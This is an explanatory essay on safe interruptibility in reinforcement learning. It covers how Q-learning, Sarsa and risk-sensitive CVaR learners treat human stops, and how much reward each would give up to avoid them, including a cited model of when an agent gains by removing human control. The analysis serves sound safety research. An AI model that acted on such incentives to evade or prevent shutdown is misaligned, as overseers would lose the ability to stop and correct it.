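# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and the incentive to avoid interruption

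## How interruptions enter what a learner optimises

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that its designers assign to what it does. Its supervisors sometimes have to stop it, perhaps because it is about to break something. A stop usually reduces the reward the program collects, so training can produce behaviour that makes stops less likely. Researchers have proved that some algorithms do not learn to resist interruption in this way, but the proofs concern learners that maximise their average reward. Designers of risk-sensitive learners aim instead for good results in the worst outcomes, which may well include an early stop.

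In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside to carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so it earns a reward of 1 per box, against 0.6 for sorting. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, someone has to shut it down and bring it inside, for a reward of 0. Counting one job at a time and ignoring the trip to the door, carrying is worth 1 in the task as designed, but with these interruptions it is worth 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting. The people who intervened changed the task by accident to one that favours staying indoors, because the learning process treated their interventions as part of the environment.

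### Returns, policies and the next action

At each moment the robot is in some state (its position, its battery level, the hour) and takes an action, which brings a reward and a new state. A policy is the rule that picks actions, or probabilities of actions, in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode; here, a shift. The total reward from a given moment on is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

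The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. As an invented example, suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 each hour over an eight-hour shift. Without discounting (γ = 1), a full shift returns 8, and a shift that someone stops after three hours returns 3. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about 5.7 and 2.7. Discounting reduces the return lost to the interruption from 5 to about 3, so even a routine setting like γ affects how much an interruption matters.

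Many algorithms learn a table of estimates Q(s, a), the average return to expect after taking action a in state s. They update each estimate using the next one, which is called bootstrapping. Two classic algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, differ in a single term of this update. In the notation below, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and η is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

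Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The term in square brackets is the target, the number towards which the estimate moves. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the robot takes next. Q-learning instead uses the action b with the highest current estimate in s′, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa is an on-policy method because it learns the value of the robot's actual behaviour, including any accidents. Q-learning is off-policy because it can learn the value of the best policy from data that another policy produced.

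Suppose a supervisor at the warehouse door makes the robot turn back half the time. Going out is worth 1, turning back is worth 0.2, driving to the door earns nothing in itself, and γ is 0.9. Without the supervisor, the robot would always go out. Sarsa's estimate for driving to the door settles around 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54. Q-learning's settles at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because its target uses the value of the best action even when the supervisor forces the robot to turn back. If the alternative is a sorting job worth 0.6, the Sarsa robot stays in the aisle, while the Q-learning robot drives to the door.

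The same thing happens when the disturbance comes from the learner's own exploration. In a standard textbook exercise, a learner crosses a grid beside a cliff and makes a random move a tenth of the time. It loses 1 point per step and 100 for a fall. Q-learning learns the short path along the edge, which would be best if the random moves stopped, but it keeps falling off while they continue. Sarsa learns a longer path further from the edge and collects more reward during training. A learner that ignores a disturbance collects less reward while the disturbance continues, whether it comes from random moves or a supervisor.

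### Three ways to record the same stop

In the door example, the interruption is an action override, meaning that someone replaces the robot's chosen action with another and the episode continues. Orseau and Armstrong base their framework on such overrides. They impose a temporary policy on the learner, so that the history looks as if the robot had decided to turn back.

A stop can also end the episode, which is then recorded as either a termination or a truncation. Termination means the episode has reached a final state, after which no reward follows. Truncation means the recording breaks off although more reward would have followed, and the learner estimates the missing reward.

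Suppose that someone presses the stop button at the end of the third hour, just after the robot has earned 1. The learner's current estimates are 5 for working on and 4 for waiting an hour, without discounting. (These numbers are again invented.)

| How the log records the stop | Algorithm | Target for the third hour |
|---|---|---|
| Action override (a forced wait) | Sarsa | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Action override (a forced wait) | Q-learning | 1 + 5 = 6 |
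| Termination | either | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Truncation | Q-learning | 1 + 5 = 6 |

The button and the robot are the same in every row. Under termination, the learner treats the third hour as if no reward follows it, and later updates carry the low value back to the earlier hours. Truncation gives the same target as Q-learning with an override by adding an estimate of future reward where the data stop.

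Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out this distinction for episodes that end when time runs out. Some time limits are part of the task. If only the boxes moved in eight hours count, the episode truly ends after the eighth hour, and the target is the last reward alone. The learner then also needs the remaining time as an input, because the same spot in the warehouse is worth more with five hours left than with five minutes. Other limits exist only for convenience in training, for instance to restart the robot often in varied places. With these limits, the learner should still add the estimated value of the last state to the last reward, which Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping.

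Three learners trained on the same small grid, in episodes cut off after three steps. The grid had a reward of 50 in one corner, a reward of 20 in the opposite corner, and a penalty of 1 per move. Ordinary Q-learning, which could not see the time remaining and treated every timeout as a true ending, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. A learner that could see the time remaining went to the nearest goal if it had enough steps and otherwise stayed put. The learner that used partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the reward of 50.

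They also trained learners on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A learner that was given the remaining time hopped efficiently, then threw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance, since falling afterwards carried no penalty. With partial-episode bootstrapping, a learner trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, make the same point with a racing car. If the finish line is a termination, a crash just beyond it does not matter, but if it is a truncation, the car learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower over the laps that count but safer.

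Gymnasium, described by Towers and colleagues, is a widely used interface between simulated environments and learning algorithms. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, returned a single "done" signal when an episode ended. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the usual rule that the Q-learning target sets the future value to zero when this signal marks a terminal state. This is correct for true endings, but if "done" also covers timeouts, the rule sets the future value to zero there too, treating every truncation as a termination.

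According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, many implementations did exactly that. The foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, looked in July 2022 at the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Only one handled the difference correctly. From version 0.26 Gym replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", and the foundation cites Pardo and colleagues on why the difference matters. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the corrected target as

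target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × value of the next state

so that only a termination removes the future. Newer libraries have followed. *Jaxnasium* (2026) has the same two signals and also stores the last observation of each finished episode, because its environments restart automatically and an algorithm would otherwise have no final state to evaluate.

Two teams could give the same robot the same stop button and get different behaviour, because whether a stop counts as a truncation or a termination depends on how the designers treat it. The Farama Foundation defines truncation by a condition outside the task's formal description, typically a time limit but possibly a robot leaving its physical bounds. Pardo and colleagues hold that their method is valid for any early ending that the environment itself did not cause. A human stop fits both descriptions if the designers regard it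 as external to the task, as Orseau and Armstrong think they should. But if a programmer writes the button into the simulation as a failure state, the software will record a termination without raising an error.

If stops are recorded as truncations, learning depends on the value estimated at the cut. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, which require enough exploration. If supervisors stop the robot every time it reaches the loading ramp, it never collects data from beyond the ramp, and its value estimate there is a guess. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted shifts from the log is also likely to introduce a bias. If people mostly step in on difficult runs, the remaining runs will overstate how well the robot performs.

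### From the average to the tail

The estimates so far are all averages. A learner that ranks policies by average return alone is risk-neutral, which suits many machines poorly. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that an autonomous car does not crash on average. Planning for the worst case is too cautious, since a car whose only aim is never to crash would stay in the garage. Engineers can add penalties for bad events and still maximise the average, but Majumdar and Pavone warn that this easily becomes "cost function hacking" and can lead to irrational behaviour. Tail objectives fall between the average and the worst case.

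Two such measures, value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), come from finance. VaR is the threshold where the worst outcomes begin. Majumdar and Pavone define it for costs; with the sign reversed for returns, VaR at level α is the largest number x such that the return falls below x with probability at most α. CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks towards zero.

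Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to compute CVaR without first finding VaR. They work with losses and label the tail by its complement, so their 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here. Rewritten for returns, their formula is

CVaR at level α = max over c of { c − (1/α) × E[ max(c − G, 0) ] }

where E stands for the average over outcomes. The number c is a trial threshold, and the second term charges for the average shortfall below it, scaled up by 1/α. Their original argument assumed a smooth distribution of losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to distributions made up of separate scenarios.

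Suppose ten equally likely shifts have returns of 2, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9 (again invented), which average 7. At α = 0.2 the tail holds the worst two shifts, so CVaR is (2 + 4)/2 = 3. The formula gives the same value at c = 7, where the average shortfall is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8 and 7 − 0.8/0.2 = 3. At c = 8 it gives only 2, so that threshold is too high. When α does not match a whole number of shifts, the tail includes part of one. At α = 0.25 it holds the 2, the 4 and half of a 7, so CVaR is (2 + 4 + 3.5)/2.5 = 3.8.

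VaR at level 0.2 is 7 for these shifts. If the worst shift returned −20 instead of 2, VaR would still be 7, but CVaR would drop from 3 to −8. This is one reason to prefer CVaR where the size of a disaster matters as well as its probability.

VaR can also make two robots look riskier together than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose that each of two independent robots has a 4 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100. At the 5 per cent level, each has a VaR of zero. The chance that at least one fails is 7.84 per cent, so the pair has a VaR of 100. The CVaR is 80 for each robot and about 103 for the pair, well below the sum of 160. Majumdar and Pavone treat subadditivity, the property that a combined risk never exceeds the sum of the separate risks, as a requirement for any sensible measure of a robot's risk. They also note that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with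 CVaR in its guidelines on market risk in 2014.

Now suppose the two low returns among the ten came from shifts that a supervisor stopped, one after two hours and the other after four. Together they make up the worst fifth. If the log records them as terminations, the average return is 7 and CVaR at level 0.2 is 3. If it records them as truncations and the learner fills in a reward of 1 for each missing hour, both returns become 8, which raises the average to 8 and CVaR to 7. The choice of record therefore changes the average by 1 and CVaR by 4.

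If an action override keeps the robot parked until the end of the shift, the episodes still run to full length, and their returns of 2 and 4 stay in the data. Q-learning handles a forced action by replacing it, in the one-step target, with the action it estimates to be best. A method that averages the returns of the worst completed shifts makes no such replacement, so it counts both returns unchanged.

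## What the safe-interruptibility theorems prove

A learner is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning do not change the policy it settles on. Orseau and Armstrong defined this property formally and proved that Q-learning has it. Their proof depends on how an interruption works, how reliably the learner responds to it, and what quantity the learner estimates.

### The interruption scheme

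An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function I takes the current situation as input and returns a number between 0 and 1, for instance 1 when someone has pressed the button. The interruption policy picks the actions during an interruption, such as stopping all motors. The third part is a number θ, also between 0 and 1, which limits how often the interruption takes effect. The learner's own policy is called the base policy. At each step the robot acts according to

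θI × interruption policy + (1 − θI) × base policy

θ is the probability that the robot responds when someone presses the button, not the probability that someone presses it. Orseau and Armstrong treat θ as part of the robot, not of the environment. At θ = 0.9, the robot does not respond to one press in ten, on average.

A designer would accept this because Q-learning is certain to find the best policy only if it keeps trying every action in every state. If θ were 1, a supervisor who always intervened could permanently block an action, so θ has to stay below 1 during learning. The definition also requires θ to approach 1, so that the button works in the long run.

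Orseau and Armstrong show how fast θ may rise. Suppose the robot has two actions at the loading ramp, and on its nth visit it explores at random with probability 1/√n, while θ is 1 − 1/√n. Even if the supervisor always intervenes, the robot tries the blocked action with probability at least ½ × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/(2n). The sum of these probabilities over all visits is infinite, which guarantees that the robot tries the action infinitely often. If the gap between θ and 1 shrank as 1/n instead, the sum could be as low as 1.3, and the robot would almost certainly stop trying the action after a few attempts.

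Even the permitted schedule is slow. In this example, a million visits to the ramp guarantee only about seven tries on average. The robot has a one in ten chance of ignoring a press on its hundredth visit and a one in a hundred chance on its ten-thousandth. A second schedule depends on the total number of steps t, with θ = 1 − c/log t. With c = 1, the robot still ignores about 7 per cent of presses after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but exploration rarer. Ignored presses matter for an emergency stop because a single one may be enough to cause the accident. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

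### Which policy counts as the right one

Interruptions can change which policy is best, as they did for the warehouse robot in the rain. Orseau and Armstrong's formal example has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the second state, while action b gives 0.9 and keeps the agent there. In the second state, a again gives 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives no reward.

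Without interruptions, always choosing action a returns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, that policy returns at most 1.75, whereas staying in the first state returns 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. A policy that maximises average return under interruption therefore avoids the only state where anyone can interrupt it.

Safe interruptibility requires the policy that always chooses a. For every initiation function and every interruption policy, there must be some sequence of θ rising to 1 that closes the gap between the average returns of the base policy and the best uninterrupted policy, measured as if no further interruption will come. The strong version requires the gap itself to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. The policy that stays in the first state has a permanent gap of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so it fails both.

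Both policies start from wherever the interrupted learner is, so the definition does not guarantee that an interruption leaves the robot in a good position. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in simulated drones whose policies carry a memory of past observations. During an override, the memory keeps updating on manoeuvres that the policy did not choose. Collisions became more likely after the policy regained control, so a learner could satisfy Orseau and Armstrong's definition and still fly badly just after an interruption. The best of three new memory designs cut these post-override collisions by 74 per cent compared with a standard one.

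### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

The proof for Q-learning has to show that what the algorithm learns does not depend on θ. When an interruption overrides the agent's action, the log records the forced action, such as turning back at the door, along with its usual consequences. The interruption changes how often each action appears in the data, but not what follows that action.

Off-policy updating comes in at the target, r + γ max_b Q(s′, b), which ignores any action that the supervisor is about to force.

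The proof then uses average return. With a suitably shrinking learning rate, each estimate settles where it equals the average of its targets:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Neither θ nor I appears in this equation. Applying its right-hand side to any set of estimates multiplies their largest error by at most γ, so the equation has only one solution, the average returns of the best uninterrupted policy. Replacing the average with CVaR would change this step.

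The agent must keep exploring, because an estimate that stops receiving updates may not reach the solution. As random exploration fades, the base policy picks the action with the highest estimate and becomes optimal. Orseau and Armstrong also assume bounded rewards and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other.

In Sarsa, the target contains the action that the robot really takes next, so the corresponding equation is

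Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ ( θI × Q(s′, forced action) + (1 − θI) × max_b Q(s′, b) ) ]

The values Sarsa learns still depend on θ. In the two-state example, as θ approaches 1, the value of a in the first state falls to at most 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. Staying with b is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to avoid the state with the button.

Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa repairs Sarsa with one change. During an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the base policy instead of the forced one. The estimates no longer depend on θ and converge to the same values as Q-learning's.

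Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether the next action in its update comes from the learner's own policy or from the interrupted behaviour. Safe Sarsa suggests that off-policy learning is not the deciding factor, and Langlois and Everitt (2021) say so explicitly in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They prove that a nearly identical algorithm ignores interruptions, even though they class it as on-policy because it evaluates the learner's current policy and never takes a maximum. They also extend the Q-learning result to any rule for replacing actions, including one where the supervisor inspects the whole policy before deciding.

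Q-learning loses this protection if the log records the action the robot chose instead of the one it carried out. Suppose the robot at the door always chooses to go out, the supervisor turns it back half the time, and the log records "go out" in both cases. Going out then appears to be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and driving to the door 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Sarsa learned the same value, so Q-learning now also prefers the sorting job worth 0.6. Langlois and Everitt note that the designer can sometimes choose which action to record, and may want to record the chosen one if the change in action comes from damage. A learner that ignores all changes to its actions will not learn to avoid damaging itself either.

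Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, could be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt show that a method that ranks policies by the total reward of complete runs finds the best policy given the interruptions, and so can learn to avoid them. Such a method has no one-step target, so it can't be fixed by replacing the forced action in that target.

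### Environments where mistakes may be permanent

A real robot can permanently break something, which violates the assumption that it can reach every state from every other. Orseau and Armstrong therefore prove a second result, for all environments that a computer program could simulate without randomness. They use a learner devised by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, which keeps a fixed list of possible environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its experience. It also occasionally takes a burst of random actions. They could not use AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, because it may stop exploring too early.

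They changed this learner in two ways. It starts its bursts more often, with probability about 1/√t instead of 1/t, which lets θ rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1) instead of 1 − 1/log(log t). After a million steps, θ can reach 0.93 instead of 0.62. The learner also keeps its plan fixed between bursts, which simplifies the proof.

Experience never contradicts the true environment, so the learner cannot move past it on the list and must eventually settle on some candidate. Suppose the policy for that candidate kept earning a noticeably lower return than the best policy. Some finite series of actions would then show that the candidate is wrong. The random bursts keep occurring and grow longer, and because θ rises slowly, infinitely many of them are not interrupted. One of these eventually contains that series and the learner drops the candidate, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

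This proof also relies on action overrides, continued exploration and average return as the measure of a good policy. It needs no off-policy update because the learner plans in its candidate environments as though nobody will interrupt. It establishes the weak version of safe interruptibility, in which stretches of bad behavior become rare but may never stop entirely.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, object to the exploration that this kind of guarantee requires. Drawing on an earlier proof, they point out that a learner guaranteed to approach the best policy in every general environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Their own agent leaves exploration to trusted mentors. It assumes that rewards could fall to a large negative number, although actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it hands control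 to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops below a threshold. They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that a mentor, not the agent, is the first to trigger any simple unprecedented event. Neither theorem rules out the agent learning to avoid handing over control.

### When the stop ends the episode

In all of Orseau and Armstrong's results, an interruption changes the robot's action but not the environment, whereas a termination changes the environment. Suppose the supervisor switches the robot off half the time as it arrives at the door, and the log records a final state with no reward. Q-learning's estimate for driving to the door becomes 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45, compared with 0.9 under the override. The robot now prefers the sorting job, and any way of preventing the shutdown that sacrifices little reward would raise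 its estimate for driving to the door.

Q-learning has still converged to the best policy for the environment recorded in the log, where half of all arrivals lead to a final state with zero value. Taking the maximum over next actions does not help, because a final state has no next actions. A permanent off state also violates the assumption that every state is reachable from every other. Restarting the robot restores reachability, but the Q-learning target still includes no reward after the stop.

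In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) assume in their proofs that the environment's transitions stay fixed, but recording an emergency stop as a termination changes them. When stops were recorded this way in a simulated lunar lander, the learner came to avoid interventions even though they carried no penalty, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore record stops as truncations.

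Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a broader negative result about learners that maximise expected reward. Corrigibility means accepting correction and shutdown, and Nayebi uses five standard conditions for it. No single reward function can satisfy all five across environments that contain a permanent off state with zero reward, an action that rewrites the reward, and harmful states that still give reward. These three features appear together, so the result does not show that termination alone causes the failure. Nayebi notes that interruptibility methods remove some incentives around shutdown but do not ensure honesty or make the agent's successors accept shutdown.

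### Several learners

Interruptions to one learner can also affect another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, while Bob, in the car behind, never does. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for following too closely. When Bob's car is very close, Adam is afraid to brake even though his brake still works, so Bob's car earns more reward by tailgating.

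Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not fit this case, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and learners that adapt to each other may never converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead propose dynamic safe interruptibility, which requires exploration to continue while θ approaches 1. It also requires that, given the current estimates, state and action, the probability of each possible update does not depend on θ.

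The second condition applies to each update separately and does not involve average return or an optimal policy. It is also weaker in one respect, because interruptions can still make some states more common in the data. If the learners could settle into several stable patterns, this may make one of them more likely.

Exploration becomes harder with more learners. Two robots may both have to explore and both escape interruption at the same moment to try a particular combination of actions. If all four probabilities shrink at the same rate, each can fall no faster than the inverse fourth root of the number of visits. The interruption probability θ therefore reaches only 0.9 by the ten-thousandth visit, compared with 0.99 for a single robot. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that such schedules are very slow. They designed them for an operator who tries to interrupt every learner at every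 step, and they expect faster schedules to be adequate in practice.

Q-learning meets the new definition if each learner sees what all the others did and keeps a separate estimate for every combination of actions. The reward and the next state depend only on the current state and that combination, so θ cannot affect the update. But each learner's table of estimates becomes large. With four robots that have five actions each, it has 625 entries for every state.

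Q-learning is not safely interruptible for independent learners, which record only their own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two learners, A and B, each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if they match. Interruptions force A to play 0 and B to play 1. Suppose B's estimates currently favour 1. When A plays 0, it earns a reward only if B is not interrupted, explores and randomly picks 0. The probability of this is (1 − θ) × ε/2, where θ is the chance that B is interrupted and ε is the chance that it explores. For ε = 0.2, the probability is 0.1 without interruptions and 0.01 at θ = 0.9. A's estimate for playing 0 therefore depends on how often B is interrupted.

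Their remedy is to signal to every learner, after each step, whether any of them was interrupted, so that they can all discard the interrupted steps. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted data introduces a bias. The proof avoids this bias by assuming that the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the actions, but not on their outcome. Without this assumption, supervisors might step in only after a robot had reached a certain place, and discarding those steps would make the place look unreachable.

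Stopping a group of agents also requires practical measures that no update rule provides. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking every process an agent has started or delegated, so that overseers can stop those too, and having a safe way to resume if the interruption proves unwarranted.

### An adversary, and states without a button

Orseau and Armstrong's definition requires the base policy to become optimal, so its random exploration has to fade. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that letting exploration fade is dangerous if an adversary can distort what the robot observes and the interruption button does not work everywhere.

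Their example, adapted here to the warehouse, has a depot where the button works and a yard where it does not. At the depot, the best action is to turn left, which leads to the yard. In the yard, turning right gives a reward of 16 and leads back to the depot, while turning left gives a reward of −30 and leaves the robot where it is. Suppose an adversary makes the yard look like the depot. A robot that always takes the action it considers best will then stay in the yard turning left forever, receiving −30 each time, and nobody can interrupt it because the button does not work there.

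If the robot instead takes the other action 5 per cent of the time, it gets back to the depot after 20 steps on average, and someone can stop it there. But without an adversary, the same randomness makes it turn left in the yard once in every 20 decisions, with a penalty of 30 each time. Åslund and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the probability of following the best policy and the probability of escaping the danger. With enough randomness, the robot does better on another route, where the reward is 15 instead of 16 but it avoids the left-turn penalty.

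Permanent exploration allows the robot to become reliably interruptible sooner. If every action keeps some fixed minimum probability, θ can rise as 1 − c/n instead of 1 − c/√n. With c close to 1, the robot ignores about one press in a hundred on its hundredth visit to a state, compared with one in ten under the slower schedule.

However, random actions can be dangerous beside a cliff. One of Åslund and colleagues' designs ranks the actions and lets the probability of the lowest-ranked ones fall to zero, which requires knowing how many actions could be dangerous. Another gives actions with low estimated values very small but nonzero probabilities.

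The paper's learner converges to the best policy that still contains the chosen amount of randomness. This policy generally falls short of Orseau and Armstrong's standard, so the paper uses the dynamic definition instead. The convergence proof assumes that the adversary has not yet interfered. Once an attack begins, the robot can escape only through its remaining randomness.

### Which assumptions the proofs need

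The table separates the assumptions that the proofs use from features that merely describe the algorithms studied.

| Assumption | Do the proofs need it? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption by action override | Yes, all of them | Keeps rewards and transitions unchanged |
| A log of the actions carried out | Yes | Credits each result to the action that caused it |
| A next action in the target that does not depend on the interruption | Yes, for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa | Removes θ from the estimates |
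| Continued exploration, with θ approaching 1 slowly | Yes, all of them | Keeps every estimate or candidate environment open to correction |
| Average return | Yes for Orseau and Armstrong's definition, no for the dynamic one | Defines the best policy and the values that the estimates reach |
| A finite table of estimates, bounded rewards and reachable states | Yes, for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa | Makes the estimates converge |
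| A computable environment without randomness | Yes, for the result on general environments | Lets experience rule out wrong candidates |
| Visible actions of other learners, or a signal of interruptions | Yes, with several learners | Keeps interruptions to others out of the estimates |
| Exploration that fades to zero | Yes for Orseau and Armstrong's definition, no for the dynamic one | Makes the final policy fully optimal |
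| Off-policy learning as such | No | Describes Q-learning; Safe Sarsa manages without a maximum |
| The exact schedules, such as 1 − c/√n | No | Give examples that explore enough |
| A particular interruption policy | No | The results hold for any |

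## When a tail objective makes avoiding interruption worthwhile

Some algorithms leave interruptions out of the return, as Q-learning does with overrides. A learner that includes them gains by preventing any stop that would reduce its reward, and its objective determines how much it will give up to do so.

### The break-even cost

In an invented example, a robot earns a reward of 1 per step for ten steps, without discounting. In one run out of ten, a supervisor stops it after the fifth step, so the run returns 5 instead of 10. The robot can prevent the stop by giving up a fixed amount of reward in every run, for instance by taking a longer route that keeps it out of the supervisor's reach. Every run then returns 10 minus that amount. The break-even amount is the one that leaves the robot equally well off with or without the detour.

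With the supervisor present, a run has a one in ten chance of being interrupted and returning 5 instead of 10. A risk-neutral learner values these runs at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, so it will give up to 0.5 of return to avoid interruption. For CVaR at level 0.2, the worst fifth of runs is half interrupted runs and half full runs. These average 7.5, so the learner will give up to 2.5. At level 0.1, the tail contains only interrupted runs, so CVaR is 5 and the learner will give up to half the return of a full run to avoid interruption.

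In general, let R be the return of a full run, L the return lost to an interruption and p its probability. If p is no larger than α, the tail holds all the interrupted runs and some full ones:

CVaR at level α = [ p(R − L) + (α − p)R ] / α = R − L × p/α

If p is larger than α, interrupted runs fill the whole tail and CVaR is R − L. Avoidance gives R minus the cost for certain, so

break-even cost = L × min(1, p/α)

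At α = 1 this is the risk-neutral figure, L × p. Smaller values of α multiply it by 1/α, up to a maximum of L. The effect is therefore largest for rare interruptions. If the supervisor stops one run in a thousand, a risk-neutral learner will give up as much as 0.005 in reward to prevent interruption, and a learner with α = 0.01 will give up as much as 0.5.

Many precautions make a stop less likely without ruling it out. Halving its probability from 0.3 to 0.15 raises the risk-neutral learner's objective by 0.75 but leaves that of a tail learner with α = 0.1 unchanged, because interrupted runs still fill the worst tenth of outcomes. Reducing the probability from 0.15 to 0.05 raises the risk-neutral learner's objective by 0.5 and the tail learner's by 2.5. A supervisor who intervenes often therefore faces little risk from a tail learner's small evasions and more from measures that nearly eliminate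 stops.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) derives when a risk-neutral agent that risks shutdown at every step gains by removing that risk. The agent earns r per step and can give up a one-time amount of reward, C, to remove the risk for good. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, leaving the humans in control is worth about 50r and removing the risk is worth 99r − C, so the agent acts if C is below about 49r. The paper does not consider tail objectives. If one applies CVaR at level 0.1 to the same model, the worst tenth of runs under human control end within eleven steps and return about 5.5r on average, which raises the threshold for C to about 94r. The threshold less than doubles because the risk-neutral agent already expects to lose half its return to shutdown.

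A learner can also improve its worst outcomes without preventing the interruption. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) applies CVaR to a scheduler that must have a finished job ready when it is interrupted at an unknown time. The scheduler can't influence that time, so it adjusts the lengths of its jobs. The robot could similarly collect more of its reward early. If it earned 8 of its 10 units in the first five steps, L would fall to 2, and so would the most reward it would give up to prevent the stop.

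### Where the factor 1/α comes from

CVaR can also be written as an average under distorted probabilities, which is called its dual form:

CVaR at level α = min over w of E[ w × G ], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

Here w assigns a weight to each outcome. The minimum puts as much weight as possible on low returns. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that this can multiply an outcome's probability by at most 1/α. The condition E[w] = 1 ensures that the distorted probabilities sum to 1.

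For α = 0.2 the limit is a factor of 5, so the chance of a stop rises from 10 to 50 per cent and the chance of a full run falls from 90 to 50. This gives 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5, as before. The learner chooses as a risk-neutral learner would if the supervisor stopped half of all runs. At α = 0.1 the stop becomes certain. At α = 0.05 the limit would allow a factor of 20, but no probability can exceed 1, which is why the break-even formula contains a minimum. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) sets out how the weights also produce the average and the worst case. At α = 1 every weight has to be 1, which gives the average, and as α approaches zero the limit disappears, which gives the worst case.

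*ACReL* (2021) trains the learner against an adversary that disturbs its course within a budget. Budgets of 1, 25 and 100 correspond to α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01. On a grid with lava, the best route runs along the lava's edge at α = 1 and makes a detour at the two smaller values. The calculation treats lava and a supervisor who might interrupt the learner the same way, because both produce runs with low returns and a detour around either takes extra steps.

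The limit of 1/α applies to complete runs. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a budget for the whole trajectory, which the adversary can use at one step or spread over many. The adversary can therefore use all of it at a single moment when someone might press the button.

### Other cautious objectives

On the same ten steps, other ways of being cautious give very different prices.

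| Objective | Value with the supervisor | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Worst case | 5 | 5 |
| 20% quantile (VaR) | 10 | 0 |
| Entropic risk, parameter 1 | 7.24 | 2.76 |

A learner that maximises the 20 per cent quantile of return has no incentive to avoid the stop, because fewer than a fifth of runs end early. But a learner that used the 9 per cent quantile would give up the full 5 units of reward to avoid it. A worst-case learner would do so even if the supervisor stopped only one run in a million.

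Entropic risk replaces the average return by

−(1/β) × ln E[ exp(−βG) ]

where a larger β means more caution. The exponential makes low returns count disproportionately. The break-even cost is (1/β) × ln(1 + p(exp(βL) − 1)), which is 2.76 for β = 1 and 0.63 for β = 0.1. It grows faster than the loss. If a stop cost 10 instead of 5, the price at β = 1 would rise to about 7.7, whereas the CVaR prices would exactly double. A designer who rescales the rewards without adjusting β therefore also changes how strongly the learner avoids interruption.

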